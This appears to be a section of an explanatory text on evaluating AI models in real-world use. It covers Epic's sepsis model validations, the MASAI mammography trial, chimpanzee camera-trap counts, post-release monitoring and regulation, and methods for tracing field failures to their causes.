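Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system tunes to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four hospital systems, while the old version ran silently on the same patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first order, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on what doctors have already done.

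The model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The score needed for that sensitivity ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. On Epic's advice, the figures also leave out patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases.

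In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition on which they had trained the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions.

Even the AUC of 0.89 overstates how useful the model is to a doctor on a ward. Emergency departments sent 68% of these patients home, and almost none of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Ranking patients only by type of encounter, such as sent home or admitted, would produce an AUC of about 0.84, calculated from the counts that Dutta and colleagues give for each type. The model didn't have this information, because nobody knows on arrival who will be admitted. But much of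 its success comes from separating people who are obviously ill from people who are not, just as the pneumonia network's pooled AUC came largely from separating two hospitals.

Early warnings may also come too late to help, since a model can predict its label hours in advance and still be slower than a good doctor. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition. The two figures come from different patients, and it is easier to decide on treatment for a written case than for a patient on a busy night.

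### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can improve care in a real setting comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, aided by the system's marks on suspicious areas.

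Screening with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the group screened without it. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good for patients, because some tumours would never have caused any harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next and include tumours that the screening missed. They had to wait two years for these results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026.

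| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivity in the table is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the first two rows. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%, but it didn't show that the procedure prevents interval cancers.

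In a trial of this kind, researchers can measure the effect of using a model without knowing how it works. Even if the system relied on some irrelevant feature of Swedish mammograms, this caused no measurable harm to the women in the trial, where radiologists read every image. The result therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the radiologists' readings. The trial did not test letting the system clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, and a country with different machines or less experienced radiologists would have to check whether it gets the same benefit.

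### Counting chimpanzees

Ecologists often care most about a quantity calculated from thousands of predictions. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (Chan, Brookes and colleagues, 2025) examines how prediction errors affect such a quantity, such as the number of chimpanzees in a forest. Researchers estimate this number from camera-trap videos, using each animal's distance from the camera to work out how many animals the cameras miss. Chimpanzees that notice a camera may approach or avoid it, which biases the estimate, so experts remove clips in which an animal reacts.

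Chan and colleagues trained a network to find these clips. Its mean average precision was 87.82% on the usual kind of test, but only 73.95% for the clips with a reaction, which it has to remove. They then applied it to 413 videos from camera locations in Taï National Park, Ivory Coast, that were not in the training data, and estimated the population with two statistical models of how the chance of detection falls with distance.

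| Clips removed by | Estimate, first model | Estimate, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,575 | 2,529 |
| The network | 2,029 | 2,235 |
| An expert | 1,680 | 1,954 |

The network removed a good part of the bias, but its estimates were still 21% and 14% above the expert's. Nobody could have calculated these percentages from the 87.82%, because the effect of a missed clip depends on how far away the animal was and how long it stayed. The estimates are also very uncertain for other reasons. The 95% confidence interval around the expert's estimate of 1,680 runs from 578 to 3,235, and using a different statistical model changes that estimate by 16%.

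In a second case, Chan and colleagues compared four systems that locate points on a pigeon's head, which biologists use to work out where the bird is looking. The system with the smallest median error in position (4.1 millimetres) had a median error of 3.6 degrees in the direction of the head. Another system had median errors of 5.3 millimetres and 3.3 degrees. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray base their claim that the systems with the best standard scores don't give the most accurate results in bird flocks on this comparison, but it is weak evidence. All four systems were within the 5 degrees that the biologists needed, and the system with the best positions also had the fewest large errors in direction. A biologist who can tolerate small errors but not large ones would do better with that system. Biologists therefore have to decide which errors matter before they can rank the systems.

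### Monitoring after release

Models need monitoring after a trial ends because patients and equipment keep changing. Mayo Clinic Platform mentions a sepsis algorithm whose accuracy dropped significantly over time. The news site STAT investigated and traced the drop to changes in the mix of patients during the Covid-19 pandemic. Monitoring is also the only practical way to detect very rare harms. If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, a hospital group would have to follow about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and someone would still have to recognise that the model had caused it.

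Monitoring a model requires comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, which may become known late or never. The MASAI trial needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. Patients whom a model clears may get no further tests, so a hospital learns much more about the model's false alarms than about its misses.

The model can also change the outcomes it is supposed to predict. A successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, and a false alarm can lead to treatment that makes it look correct. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason unrelated to infection, and the model raises a false alarm. The doctor orders a culture and a course of antibiotics as a precaution. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis,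 and the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. This can't have happened in the silent test in Boston, but alerts from the new version were live in the four-hospital study, so it could have raised that version's score there. The overall rate of sepsis in that study stayed close to its earlier level, which suggests that the effect was small.

A hospital could keep an unaffected comparison group by hiding the scores of a small random sample of patients. This is easy to defend until a trial shows that the alerts help.

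Regulators have paid more attention to accuracy before release than to performance in use. MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that neither American nor European rules explicitly required a medical AI to improve patients' outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still clear many devices without a randomised trial, by comparing them with a device already on the market. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers plan how to monitor performance after release, and that September it asked the public how best to measure performance in real use. The EU AI Act requires more for high-risk systems, which under its 2024 text include most AI medical devices that need outside certification. It requires providers to test these systems, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness,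 and collect performance data for as long as the systems are in use, but these duties did not yet apply as of October 2026. The Act permits real-world testing under certain safeguards but does not require a field trial.

### From a field failure to its cause

Field results show where to look for a cause. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.61 when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions from before an order for fluids, and 0.53 when they counted only those from before a blood culture. The lower second figure suggests the cause is the culture or something that happens at about the same time. It doesn't show that the model responds to either, because patients are also sicker by the time a doctor orders a culture.

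A researcher can separate these explanations by deleting the antibiotic order from a patient's record as it stood at a particular hour, leaving the temperature and blood pressure unchanged, and running the model again. The first version of the Epic model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds. If the order has a weight of β, deleting it divides the odds by e^β, whatever the rest of the record contains. With a weight of 1.1, the order would triple the odds and raise a predicted risk of 5% to about 14%. The second version combines many decision trees, so the effect of an order can vary from patient to patient, and the researcher has to average it over many records.

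This shows that the model relies on the order, but not how much harm that does. The harm depends on how often an alert comes only after the order, so the researcher has to go back to the field data and count the alerts that would disappear without the order. If there are few, something else is causing the late warnings.

The same approach would work for the rejected photographs in Thailand. The nurses worked in dim rooms and were in a hurry, and either could explain a blurred or dark image. Photographing the same eyes with the lamp on and off would show how much the light matters. If it matters a lot, the health ministry could give better lamps to half the clinics, chosen at random, and see whether the share of rejected images falls there.

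A remedy needs to be tested in the field too, because it may work for a reason other than the one expected, or fail because the original problem had a second cause. Between the two versions of its sepsis model, Epic changed the type of model, began tuning it to each hospital and adopted a new definition of sepsis, which makes it hard to tell why the model improved. The four-hospital study compared the versions on the same patients, so it is convincing evidence that the second one predicts sepsis better. To learn which change was responsible, a hospital would have to run versions that differ by only one change, side by side and without showing clinicians the predictions.
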